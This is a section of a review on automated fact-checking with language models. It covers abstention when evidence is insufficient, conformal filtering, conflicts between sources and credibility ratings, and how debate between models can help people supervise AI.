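In their October 2026 study of consensus claims in science, Ai and colleagues justify their rule by analogy with hypothesis testing. A scientific claim carries the burden of proof, so nobody should accept it until evidence establishes it. They say *refuted* therefore means that the evidence doesn't warrant accepting the claim, not that the claim is false. That is a sensible convention for database curators, but members of the public will probably read "refuted" as "false".

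The rule also depends on the verifier knowing how thorough the search was, and the evidence set doesn't show that. *Towards Explainable Fact Checking* (2021) points out that a model can't tell when important evidence exists outside the documents it received. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the experts on 60.3% of 406 claims about proteins when it read one abstract chosen by experts, and on 52.2% when it read five abstracts from a single search. In both conditions it returned *refuted* too often, because it treated a lack of support in a handful of abstracts as if a thorough search had found no support.

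The claims about nuclear physics show how much harm this can do. Each asserts that some nucleus has an excited state with a particular half-life, and 77 of the 85 claims are true. FIRE agreed with the experts on 8% of them and abstained on 12%, which leaves 80% with the wrong verdict. Unless some runs failed, it must have refuted at least 60 true claims. ReAct, with the same model, search tool and label definitions, agreed with the experts on only 18%, but it abstained on 71% and was wrong on about 11%, so its output would have misled far fewer readers.

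The benchmark can't fully test whether a verifier should treat missing evidence as refutation. Most of its *refuted* labels rest on evidence against the claim, such as later observations that ruled out a planet or a paper reporting that one protein does not regulate another. For the cell-signalling claims, Ai and colleagues deliberately left out interactions that curators had rejected only because they lacked primary evidence.

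### Do verifiers notice what is missing?

The most direct test is to remove some of the evidence that settles a claim and see whether the verdict changes. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022), in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, ran this test on three small language models (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT), using claims that all three had judged correctly from the full evidence. The claims came from the datasets FEVER, HoVer and VitaminC, the last of which was built from factual edits to Wikipedia. A program deleted either a whole sentence of evidence or a phrase the sentence didn't need to be grammatical, such as the year in a release date or "heavily" in a sentence about who had "heavily revised" a screenplay.

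Human annotators then judged whether the remaining text was still sufficient. Atanasova and colleagues gave them 1,000 cases in which all three models still considered the evidence sufficient, and the annotators disagreed in 430. In another 1,000 cases all three models considered it insufficient, and there the annotators agreed in 972. So when these models reported a gap it was nearly always real, but they overlooked many others. (The 43% is not a rate for all deletions, because the team chose equal numbers of cases by how the models had voted.)

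Missing sentences were much harder for the models to detect than missing phrases. When all three models accepted the remaining evidence, it was in fact insufficient in 78% of cases where a sentence had been removed from the evidence for a HoVer claim, compared with about a quarter of cases where a phrase had been removed from the evidence for any claim. The missing sentence in HoVer often links two articles, so this is the same weakness that FactCG later measured by removing a needed sentence. The models detected 63% of the gaps left by removing dates but only 21% of those left by removing adverbs.

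Training on incomplete evidence helps a verifier recognise when evidence is insufficient. Atanasova and colleagues made extra training examples by deleting parts of the evidence, and kept those in which the other two models agreed that something necessary was missing. Adding these examples raised BERT's macro-F1 at recognising insufficient evidence for HoVer claims from 58 to 75. Its score on the ordinary test rose only from 80.8 to 81.9, so that test evidently measures little of this skill.

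What a verifier learns from such training depends on how the examples were made, which *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) examines. FEVER has no annotated evidence for its *not enough information* claims, so a developer has to supply some text. If the developer pairs each claim with a random passage, a verifier can succeed by noticing that the passage is about a different subject. It may never learn to recognize when a passage is on topic but lacks the needed fact, such as a recall notice that gives no reason for the recall.

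Pavlíček and colleagues report that no system in the 2025 AVeriTeC shared task scored above 0.1 on the claims labelled *not enough evidence* or on those labelled *conflicting evidence*. One likely reason is that most of the test claims were refuted, so a team lost little by neglecting the two rarer labels. Another may be that a system's evidence had to resemble the annotators' evidence. For a claim that nobody could settle, the annotators' evidence records failed searches, which a system has no particular reason to repeat.

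### Sufficient for some answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies the same problem in question answering. It calls a context sufficient if it contains what a reader needs for a definite, plausible answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Because the answer need not be correct, a program can apply the definition without knowing the correct answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro classified 115 difficult, human-labelled examples with 93% accuracy.

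Joren and colleagues used that label to separate two kinds of failure. The larger models of the time (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) usually answered well when the context was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it wasn't. The smaller Mistral 3 and Gemma 2 often answered wrongly or abstained even with sufficient context. Retrieval also made the larger models abstain less often. Claude declined 84% of the questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini went from declining all of them to declining 19%. Retrieval improved accuracy overall, but a page on the right subject seems to make a model more likely to answer whether or not the page contains the answer.

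Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would discard some correct answers. In the study, models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Sometimes a model could answer without the text, and sometimes the text supplied one fact the model lacked. On yes-or-no questions, a model could also be right by chance, as a claim checker can. Whether these answers are worth keeping depends on whether the user needs a source.

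These models are from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. Joren and colleagues tried to teach models to abstain by fine-tuning them on examples whose answer was "I don't know", but the models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

### Coverage and error

A system that may abstain needs two scores, because it can avoid every error by never answering. Coverage is the share of claims on which it gives a verdict of supported or refuted. Selective error is the share of those verdicts that are wrong. If *A* is the set of answered claims among *n*, then

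$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|A|}{n}, \qquad \text{selective error} = \frac{\text{wrong verdicts in } A}{|A|}$$

The usual method is selective prediction, in which the verifier assigns a confidence to each verdict and withholds verdicts below a threshold. The table gives results for an invented verifier on 100 claims. The last two columns show its total penalty if each abstention adds 1 and each wrong verdict adds either 2 or 10.

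| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Selective error | Right verdicts withheld | Cost if an error costs 2 | Cost if an error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 20 | 20% | 0 | 40 | 200 |
| 0.60 | 80 | 11 | 14% | 11 | 42 | 130 |
| 0.80 | 50 | 3 | 6% | 33 | 56 | 80 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1 | 5% | 61 | 82 | 90 |

The verifier should answer every claim if errors do little harm, but only half of them if errors do serious harm. The strictest threshold would avoid two more wrong verdicts but withhold 28 more right ones. No threshold is best for every use, and a developer who reports selective error without coverage doesn't show how many claims the verifier left unanswered.

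The trade-off between coverage and error depends on how well the confidence scores predict correctness. If they were unrelated to correctness, raising the threshold would lower coverage without reducing error. Joren and colleagues improved the ranking of answers by confidence by combining the model's stated confidence with a second model's label for whether the context was sufficient. On one dataset, this raised Gemini's accuracy on the questions it answered by more than five percentage points at about 70% coverage. The sufficiency label did not help Gemma on a harder dataset, where only 18% of its answers were correct overall.

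### Conformal filtering

A threshold chosen by eye comes with no promise about future claims. Conformal filtering chooses it from labelled examples in a way that gives one. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied the method to a system that makes up to three linked searches. The procedure has five steps:

1. The system answers *n* calibration questions, and a program splits each answer into atomic claims. A labeller with access to the reference answer and the evidence marks each claim as supported or not.
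2. Every claim gets a score that can be computed without the labels.
3. For each calibration answer, the program finds the lowest cutoff that removes all the unsupported claims. If the claims scored 0.50, 0.38 and 0.20 and only the middle one was unsupported, the cutoff must be just above 0.38, and the supported claim at 0.20 is lost too. An answer with no unsupported claims gets a cutoff of zero.
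4. The program sorts the *n* cutoffs and takes the one at position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉, rounding up, where *α* is the tolerated failure rate. With nine calibration answers and *α* = 0.20, that is the eighth smallest.
5. For a new question, the system deletes every claim that scores below this cutoff and shows what is left.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − *α*, the filtered answer contains no unsupported claim. The new answer has its own lowest safe cutoff, which is unknown. If the new question is like the calibration questions, this cutoff is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of their cutoffs. With nine calibration questions, it is therefore no higher than the eighth-lowest cutoff in at least eight cases out of ten.

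The guarantee assumes that a new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, meaning that shuffling it in among them would make no statistical difference. This assumption fails if a developer calibrates on trivia and users ask about medicine, or if the subject matter drifts over time. The guarantee also requires correct labels. Rehman and Yeh used the same model to write the answers and label the claims, so strictly their guarantee is about which claims that model labels as supported.

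The score they used comes from earlier work on single searches:

$$R(c) = \max_{d}\; \max\bigl(0,\ \text{sim}(x, d)\cdot \text{sim}(c, d)\bigr)$$

Here *x* is the question, *c* the claim, *d* a retrieved document and sim the similarity of their embeddings. A claim scores high if some document resembles both the question and the claim. The score measures relevance, not entailment, so a false claim can score high if it closely resembles a relevant document.

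Without filtering, between 56% and 76% of the answers were fully supported, depending on the model and dataset. With a 95% target, between 95.8% and 97.2% were fully supported, which met the target. But an answer with every claim deleted counts as fully supported. The next table excludes these empty answers from its reliability figures.

| Model and questions | Answers not empty, 90% target | Fully supported, of those | Answers not empty, 95% target | Fully supported, of those |
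|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 60.6% | 87.1% | 22.0% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 66.5% | 84.5% | 31.9% | 92.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 63.0% | 85.4% | 51.4% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, HotpotQA | 51.8% | 83.8% | 10.8% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 32.0% | 73.9% | 9.7% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 78.0% | 89.5% | 48.4% | 95.1% |

On HotpotQA, GPT-4o-mini scored 97.2% against a target of 95%, but about nine in ten of its answers were empty, and about one in five of the rest contained an unsupported claim. The guarantee allows this because it covers all answers together, including empty ones.

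Some of the loss comes from the small calibration sets. Each had 30 answers, so for a 95% target the rule in step 4 picks position 30, the highest of the 30 cutoffs, and one bad calibration answer determines how much the system can say. More calibration data would fix that, but it wouldn't improve the score itself. On two datasets, GPT-4o-mini's surviving answers became slightly less reliable when the target rose, as one might expect if some unsupported claims are among the highest scorers. But each test set had only about three non-empty answers, so that drop could easily be chance.

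### Does abstaining pay?

Three other studies from 2026 measured how much a verifier gains from being allowed to abstain. Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, gave GPT-5.4 web search, scholarly search, a tool for running code and the option of answering *uncertain*. It gave a verdict on 89 of 95 claims and was right on 97.8% of those. The same model with web search and no option to abstain was right on 97.9% of all 95. Both systems made two errors, but the one that could abstain also left six claims undecided, so it did worse however errors and abstentions are weighted. The claims were probably too easy to show a benefit, since GPT-5.4 without any tools got all but three right.

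*MiniVer-V* (Chen, Kong and Cai, 2026) uses harder material, claims about 195 short videos. Annotators considered 59 of these impossible to settle from the available evidence. For example, a video of a real flood can't show that the flood happened in the city and year stated in the claim. When Claude Sonnet 4 chose its own evidence and gave a verdict in a single step, it returned *supported* or *refuted* for 95% of the unsettled claims.

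Their remedy is a gate. The program adds evidence one piece at a time, most relevant first, and after each addition asks the model whether it has enough for a confident verdict. If the model still isn't confident after up to ten pieces, the program abstains. With the gate, the system correctly abstained on 39% of unsettled claims, up from 20%. The published rates imply 11 more correct abstentions and 14 more unnecessary ones. Seven of the unnecessary ones replaced correct verdicts, so the net gain was four correct answers. Giving the model all the evidence and rejecting verdicts below 0.8 confidence did about as well overall (macro-F1 of 0.525, against 0.510 for the gate), but the gate needed only a sixth of the evidence.

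Even a capable model can abstain mostly on claims it would have judged correctly. In *Rethinking LLM Verification*, Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 judge each option of medical multiple-choice questions against a curated line of reasoning. When it had to choose true or false, it was right on 95.6% of the options. When it could also answer *unknown*, it did so for 3.2% of them, its overall accuracy fell to 92.9%, and its accuracy on the options it did judge rose only to 96.0%. If its other answers stayed the same, it would have judged more than four fifths of the *unknown* options correctly. That estimate is rough, because DeepSeek-R1's accuracy differed by a point between two such runs in which it almost never abstained.

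A verifier may instead guess when evidence is missing, and the usual scores can hide this. Ai and colleagues asked two models to judge the exoplanet claims from memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained on 89% and agreed with the experts on 7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 3% and agreed on 46%, which is no better than chance because about half the claims are true. Judged by agreement alone, Gemini looks more than six times as good as Claude, but about half of its verdicts were wrong and a reader couldn't have told which. A verifier that abstains too often can be just as useless. OpenScholar, a system for answering questions from scientific papers, abstained on 58% of the protein-interaction claims and agreed with the experts on 36%, while Claude agreed on 63% without any papers.

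An abstention is more useful if it triggers a search for more evidence. Ranjan and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 write out its own reasoning about a question and then judge each option against it. Whenever the model answered *unknown*, the program looked up the option in SNOMED CT, a standard medical terminology, and the model judged all the options again. The share of questions answered correctly rose from 82.9% to 92.5%. Part of that gain comes from the scoring, since *unknown* counted as an error in the first round and hardly any *unknown* answers remained after the second. On single options, accuracy after the second round was 96.2%, only slightly above the 95.6% the same model achieved with curated reasoning when it was not allowed to answer *unknown*.

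## How do verifiers handle irrelevant, outdated or contradictory sources?

A search can also return the passage that settles a claim along with outdated figures, passages about something else and statements that contradict it. The verifier then has to determine why the passages differ, because the right response depends on the reason.

### Five problems, five responses

*DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google, sorts conflicts between search results by how a person would deal with them. Most of the examples below come from its dataset. The one about the footballer Paul Pogba comes from *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

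| Problem | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| A passage is irrelevant | The question is when the Titanic set sail, and one passage gives the time it anchored off Ireland the next day | Ignore the passage |
| A passage is outdated | Three pages put the number of countries with same-sex marriage at 35, 37 and 38 | Use the newest figure |
| The question is ambiguous | The "biggest" airport is King Fahd in Saudi Arabia by area, but Atlanta by passengers | Report both answers |
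| A source is unreliable | Mehr News Agency reported that Pogba had quit the French team, while the BBC reported that he called the story "total fake" | Discount the unreliable source |
| Good sources disagree | Medical sources differ on whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Report the disagreement |

To check an old claim, a verifier needs the newest figure from the time the claim was made. If somebody claimed in 2022 that 32 countries had legalised same-sex marriage, a later page with a higher number doesn't refute it. For the claim that King Fahd is the biggest airport, the most useful reply gives a verdict for each meaning of "biggest". AVeriTeC's fourth verdict is for sources that openly disagree, although competing systems have rarely got it right.

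Cattan and colleagues collected 458 questions that seemed likely to produce conflicts, along with about nine Google results for each. Two annotators labelled the type of conflict and a third reviewed the label. They found no conflict for 161 questions, compatible answers to an ambiguous question for 115, conflicting opinions or research for 115, outdated information for 62, and misinformation for only five. Misinformation was probably rare because Google already ranks unreliable pages lower.

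When the team gave models the search results and simply asked for an answer, 59% to 68% of the responses were of the right kind. A language model graded the responses and agreed with human graders on 89% of a sample. For questions with just one correct answer, 87% to 92% of the responses included it. But the models often presented it badly, for example by offering an old count of visitors to the International Space Station as a competing answer to the new one.

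The next table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode on. In the middle column, the model predicted the type of conflict and then used its prediction in answering. In the last column, it received the annotators' label.

| Type of conflict | Ordinary prompt | Type predicted first | Correct type given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Ambiguous question | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
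| Outdated or false information | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

Predicting the type first helped almost entirely with conflicting opinions, where about 43 more responses were of the right kind. The ordinary prompt often led the model to present one side only, or to favour one. There was a small cost on questions without a conflict, where about six more responses were wrong. The last column is hard to reach in practice because the best model predicted the type correctly for only 65% of the questions. (Another dataset, RAMDocs, mixes ambiguity, misinformation and irrelevant passages in the same evidence set, and its makers' system, MADAM-RAG, deals with them through debate.)

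### How noise gets in

*LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval* (2026) defines noise as retrieved text that uses up the model's budget without helping, or that misleads it. Noise gets in because search methods favor text that resembles the claim. A forum post reading "Did Acme recall 10,000 heaters in 2019?" contains nearly every word of the claim that it did, but isn't evidence for it. A table in Acme's annual report might settle the question but resemble the claim much less.

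For *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) built the DRUID dataset from real claims and web pages. They took 1,329 claims from seven fact-checking sites and searched Google and Bing for each. They split the top pages into paragraphs and used a commercial reranking model to select the best ones. Each claim has up to five passages, including the fact-checkers' own summary. Annotators considered most of the 5,490 passages relevant, but half of them either took no clear position on the claim or weren't sufficient to settle it.

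People can also plant documents to mislead a fact-checking system, and ordinary search tools don't check whether a document is true.

Some recent systems try to remove noise before verification. *A Fact-Checking Framework with Denoising Evidence Retrieval and LLM-Based Debate Verification* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes SLED, which keeps only the passages that a trained model judges credible and necessary. A language model then generates arguments for and against the claim, and a small model trained on those arguments gives the verdict. Yang and colleagues report the best results so far on HoVer and on CHEF, a Chinese dataset. Since SLED changes both the evidence and the way the verdict is reached, its overall score doesn't show how much the filtering contributed.

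*Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate* (2026) keeps the claim whole, searches for the people and things it names, and condenses the results into evidence written for that claim. The condensed evidence rated higher than the original for factuality, conciseness and completeness. Searching for too many names or keeping too many documents could lower accuracy. Similarly, in the study of scientific claims by Ai and colleagues, Claude did better with short extracted facts than with the papers they came from.

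Removing passages is also risky. If nine pages repeat a rumour and one denies it, a filter based on agreement or similarity may discard the denial.

### What sways the verdict

Even when every passage is relevant, a model may follow one for a poor reason. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) studied this in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* using ConflictingQA, a set of contested yes-or-no questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. For each question, they collected web passages on both sides, then asked a model to answer using only one passage for "yes" and one for "no". They ran each pairing in both orders because models can favour a passage for its position. A passage's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model gave that passage's answer.

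They then edited passages and measured the change in win rate. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had no effect or slightly lowered the win rate. Making the passage look more relevant helped. Putting "The following text is about the question:" and the question itself at the top raised the win rate substantially, though it added no evidence. When the team asked the models to rate how convincing each passage was, the ratings had little relation to the win rates.

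These models were from 2023, and GPT-4 was an exception to part of the pattern. The other four more often favored passages whose embeddings were closer to the question's, but for GPT-4 this link was weak or absent.

DRUID gives a different picture of shared words. Hagström and colleagues measured how far a single passage moves a model's judgement in the passage's direction. A model first gives the probabilities of *true*, *false* and *none* for the claim from memory, then again after reading the passage. The change for each answer *t* is a fraction of the largest change possible:

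$$\Delta(t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{P_{\text{after}}(t) - P_{\text{before}}(t)}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(t)} & \text{if the probability rises} \\[2ex] \dfrac{P_{\text{after}}(t) - P_{\text{before}}(t)}{P_{\text{before}}(t)} & \text{if it falls} \end{cases}$$

The score is the average of the three changes, where a change counts as positive if it goes in the direction the passage supports and negative if it doesn't. Suppose a passage refutes the claim, and the probability of *true* falls from 0.60 to 0.15, *false* rises from 0.30 to 0.80 and *none* falls from 0.10 to 0.05. The changes are 0.75, 0.71 and 0.50, all in the right direction, so the score is 0.65. A negative score means the model moved, on average, away from the passage's position.

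On DRUID, this score had almost no correlation with how many words the passage shared with the claim. This may be compatible with Wan and colleagues' result, because they showed models competing passages together, so a small advantage in apparent relevance could decide the answer. Hagström and colleagues showed one passage at a time, measured resemblance differently and tested other models, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. Both studies found that references to outside sources hardly mattered. In DRUID, refuting passages had more influence when they came from fact-checking sites, possibly because these address the claim directly and state their conclusions plainly.

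The model's memory can also conflict with the evidence. For 58% of the DRUID passages that supported a claim, Llama had judged the claim false from memory. Earlier researchers found that when artificial passages were written to contradict what a model had learned, the model sometimes shifted away from what the passages said. Hagström and colleagues saw the same shift on two artificial datasets but rarely on DRUID. Memory may therefore be less of an obstacle with real evidence than the artificial tests suggested, at least for these two small models.

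The position and repetition of evidence also matter. *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval* warns that models often overlook decisive evidence in the middle of a long prompt. Repetition is harder to deal with because agreement between sources is often a good reason to believe a claim, but not when the sources have copied each other or are all unreliable.

### Does it help to know the source?

Ge and colleagues tested whether information about sources helps a model resolve conflicts between them. Their dataset, CONFACT, began with 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had judged true or false, 566 from AVeriTeC and 2,614 from a larger collection called FactCheckQA. GPT-4 turned each claim into a yes-or-no question, and the team saved the top ten Google results for each. GPT-4 then judged three times whether each page supported or refuted the claim, using the page's address, its text, and its text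 with written reasoning, and the majority verdict was used. It found both supporting and refuting pages for 611 claims, about one in five.

Human annotators checked these conflicts and confirmed them for 287 claims, fewer than half. Some apparent conflicts were therefore GPT-4's misreadings, or at least cases where the annotators read the evidence differently.

The main experiments used Llama 3.1, Qwen 2 and Mistral, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model received the five paragraphs that BM25 ranked highest. The team compared four methods that gave the model no information about sources. The model could answer directly, answer separately for each paragraph and take a majority vote, follow an instruction to look for misleading passages and ignore them, or reason in writing before answering.

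The information about sources came from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website whose reviewers rate news outlets for bias and factual reliability. The team tried using it at three stages. They removed documents from sources with low ratings, added a credibility score to each paragraph's relevance score when ranking, or put a description of the source next to each paragraph in the prompt. The ranking formula was

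$$s = s_{\text{relevance}} + 0.8\, s_{\text{credibility}}$$

The table gives macro-F1 on all 611 claims.

| Method | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Without source information* | | | |
| Direct answer | 66.1 | 46.0 (probably a misprint) | 70.8 |
| Majority vote over paragraphs | 46.0 | 45.9 | 45.8 |
| Told to ignore misleading passages | 63.3 | 69.5 | 70.7 |
| Written reasoning | 68.5 | 67.7 | 71.5 |
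| *With MBFC's ratings* | | | |
| Low-rated sources removed | 66.3 | 69.9 | 71.0 |
| Credibility added to the ranking | 62.8 | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Source descriptions, direct answer | 68.0 | 70.5 | 73.1 |
| Source descriptions, told to ignore misleading passages | 64.6 | 70.1 | 69.0 |
| Source descriptions, written reasoning | 68.3 | 67.8 | 73.9 |

Adding source descriptions helped a little, changing macro-F1 by between −1.7 and +2.4 points when the way of answering stayed the same, excluding the doubtful figure for Qwen. On the 287 claims whose conflicts people had confirmed, the range was −2.6 to +4.5. Ge and colleagues report a 10% absolute gain for Llama, but their published results don't contain one. Llama's best score was 69.3 with source information and 68.5 without it. The 69.3 score used additional descriptions written by a language model.

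Adding source credibility to the paragraph ranking made results worse. A paragraph from a highly rated source may contain nothing useful about the claim and can displace a useful one. Giving the model ten paragraphs instead of five didn't help.

The majority vote experiment shows little about how well counting passages could work. The correct answer is "no" for 486 of the 611 questions, and the vote was right on 486 to 488, depending on the model, so the models must have answered "no" almost every time. Accuracy is also a poor measure here, because always answering "no" would be 79.5% accurate. Apart from the majority vote, only four of the tested combinations did better. All four used source descriptions, and the best reached 80.7%.

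An appendix to *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* gives better evidence about repetition. In some of the 50 Llama errors it examines, three unreliable sources supported one answer and a single authoritative source contradicted them. The model frequently sided with the three, even though it had MBFC's ratings. In another case, two sources disagreed on whether climate change has made hurricanes more frequent, and the model followed the one with more of the question's keywords. In the appendix's test of GPT-4o-mini, macro-F1 rose from 70.4 to 71.3 with the ratings, so their small benefit wasn't limited to the three smaller models.

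People also found the task difficult. Four language-technology researchers each judged ten claims and were right about half the time, with or without information about the sources. They often answered "unsure", which may be sensible when evidence conflicts but counts as an error in a test that accepts only "yes" or "no".

### Five passages, two sources

Suppose the claim is that Acme's heaters caused 40 house fires in 2019, and the search returns five passages. A consumer blog gives a figure of 40, and two other websites copied the blog. The fire service's annual report attributes four fires to the heaters. The fifth passage is a buyer's guide that doesn't mention fires, so the verifier should ignore it. Let the blog and its copies have a credibility of 0.7 and the fire service 0.9.

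| Method | For the claim | Against it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count passages | 3 | 1 | supported |
| Count independent sources | 1 | 1 | tie |
| Weight every passage by credibility | 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 | 0.9 | supported |
| Weight each independent source by credibility | 0.7 | 0.9 | refuted, narrowly |

A verifier needs to score sources for credibility and also count how many are independent. If it only scores credibility, a claim from a fairly credible source still outweighs the others when enough websites repeat it. Counting independent sources prevents this, but on its own it gives a blog the same weight as an official report.

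Adding scores is also a crude way to combine them. If credibility is the probability that a source is right when it takes a side, and the sources err independently, a source with credibility *r* multiplies the odds by *r*/(1 − *r*) when it supports the claim and divides them by the same amount when it refutes it. Starting from even odds, the correct calculation is

$$\text{odds} = \frac{0.7/0.3}{0.9/0.1} \approx 0.26, \qquad P(\text{true}) \approx 0.21$$

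Treating the copies as independent would cube the numerator and raise the probability to 0.59. The claim would then look more likely true than false, based on the same two pieces of information.

Finding copied reports is the hard part. Shared sentences and links reveal some of them, but two newspapers can rewrite the same press release in different words. Sources may also be partly independent, as when an editor makes a few calls before reprinting a story.

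Several recent studies address this through instructions. *GPE* (2026), a benchmark for fact-checking systems, tells its search program to avoid sources that repeat the same original and to look for counter-evidence when everything it has found supports the same conclusion. A prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) forbids the model to decide whether a claim is true by counting sources or relying on its own memory. *DRNOISE* (2026), which tests research agents on misleading evidence, includes a stricter instruction that requires two independent records, not summaries, before the agent answers. Under that rule, the agent in the Acme case would look for the fire service's individual reports, which would be more useful than any score for the blog.

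However, telling the model to disregard how many passages are on each side may not be enough. Ge and colleagues tried this instruction in one prompt, as part of a two-stage method in which the model first sorted the passages into supporting and refuting. With MBFC's ratings, this method scored only 64.4 for Qwen and 64.5 for Mistral, well below direct answers with source descriptions. The method differed in other ways too, so the instruction may not explain the low scores.

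### Who sets the credibility scores?

The scores in CONFACT come from one website, MBFC, so any systematic bias among its reviewers passes into the verdicts, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. If the reviewers are too harsh on outlets from one country or political camp, the verifier will tend to reject claims that only those outlets support, and a user who sees just the verdict won't know why. The process could also become circular, because failed fact-checks lower an outlet's rating, which then influences later fact-checks.

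A single score per outlet is also too coarse, because a newspaper can be more careful about football than about medicine, or become less careful after a change of owner. Many sources have no score. When Hagström and colleagues used MBFC's lists to look for unreliable sources in DRUID, they could get no result for 26% of the passages.

The alternatives to expert ratings have their own biases. CONFACT's annotators rated about 95% of mainstream news sources as reliable or neutral, while MBFC's reviewers considered about 30% of them unreliable. Ge and colleagues suspect that the annotators trusted familiar names. A language model can write a profile of any outlet from search results, but when the team used a model to sort outlets into high, medium and low credibility, its labels matched human labels only 70% of the time. One faulty profile described Tax Research UK as highly reliable, and on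 a question about the government deficit, the verifier followed that outlet instead of the fact-checking charity Full Fact.

*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) distinguishes presumed credibility, which comes from general assumptions about a source, from reputed credibility, which comes from what third parties report about it. A verifier without credibility ratings still relies on general assumptions, or on resemblance and repetition, so leaving the ratings out doesn't make it neutral. A reasonable compromise is to show users which rating affected the verdict and let them substitute another. Wan and colleagues note that people disagree about which websites are credible and may not want a model to choose for them.

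Some conflicts can be resolved without rating the sources. In the Pogba case, the BBC article reports what Pogba said about his own plans, which would be strong evidence even in a much less respected outlet.

### Searching for the opposite claim

A verifier can weigh evidence for and against a claim only if its search finds both. *Contradiction to Consensus* (Biswas and Uzuner, 2026) therefore searches Wikipedia, the medical database PubMed and Google twice, once with the claim and once with a negated version that a language model writes. A program keeps the sentences from each source that are most similar to the claim. A language model then gives a verdict based on each source separately and another based on all of them together.

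The generated negations don't always contradict the original claim. From "A deficiency of vitamin B12 increases homocysteine", the model produced "A surplus of vitamin B12 decreases homocysteine", but both could be true. From the claim that 5% of deaths around birth are due to low birth weight, it produced the claim that 95% are not, which means the same thing. Searching with these negations may still find useful pages because the wording is different, but it doesn't specifically target contradictory evidence. Even a true negation may not change the results much. Wan and colleagues also searched for both sides of each question, and the two searches returned many of the same pages.

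Biswas and Uzuner tested five language models on four datasets. Adding the second search raised accuracy in 44 of the 60 combinations of model, dataset and source. With Google, accuracy rose in 18 of 20 cases, by 1.7 percentage points on average. The comparison doesn't include a second search with a simple paraphrase, so some or all of the gain may come from searching twice.

Merging the sources was less successful, beating the best single source in only eight of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Some models improved a lot on AVeriTeC, where Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters went from 44% with Google alone to 57%, although always answering "refuted" would still do better. On LIAR, a set of political claims, adding Wikipedia and PubMed to Google lowered scores from 38–42% to 29–32%. A medical database contains little about a politician's voting record, so extra sources mostly add noise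 for these claims.

The most distinctive part of the system is that it shows users how the sources differ. For each source, the program records the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to its chosen verdict:

$$\text{conf} = \log P(\text{chosen verdict} \mid \text{claim, evidence from this source})$$

Biswas and Uzuner treat similar values across sources as agreement and widely spread values as disagreement. On average, confidence was highest when all three sources led to the same verdict and lowest when each led to a different one.

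For a single claim, though, the spread can be misleading. If the model answers *supported* with a probability of 0.90 using Wikipedia and *refuted* with a probability of 0.90 using Google, both confidence values are about −0.11 and the spread is zero, even though the verdicts are opposite. Users therefore need to see each source's verdict next to its confidence. They also need the dates of the passages, because the system doesn't consider time when it searches, and two sources that appear to disagree may have been written in different years.

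## How is retrieval built into a debate, and what gains are reported?

A verifier that receives evidence on both sides of a claim can still overlook some of it. In a debate, models argue for different verdicts before a judge, and each can point out what the others leave out. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Several teams have since combined debate with retrieval to check claims or answer questions.

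### The argument for debate

In the game that Irving and colleagues describe, two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A judge picks as the only winner the model that gave the most true and useful information. If the question is where to go on holiday, one model might suggest Alaska and the other Bali. The first replies that Bali is impossible because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge didn't have to think of the passport because the first model had a reason to mention it, which was to win.

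A debate can also settle a large question by examining a small part of it. Suppose a model states how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge can't count them, but can ask for a figure for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of these figures is wrong, and the opponent identifies a wrong one. The first model then splits that half, and after about 20 steps the two models disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect debaters, a judge limited to fast computations can settle every problem in a very large class called PSPACE. A judge who can only check a single model's answer can settle only the problems in a class called NP, which most computer scientists believe is smaller.

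When retrieved documents are too long for the judge to read in full, each side can show the judge short passages from them. If one side quotes Acme's recall notice but leaves out a later correction, the other side gains by quoting the correction. The judge then only has to compare the two passages. This works only if the passages are genuine, which a program can check by searching for each quotation in its source.

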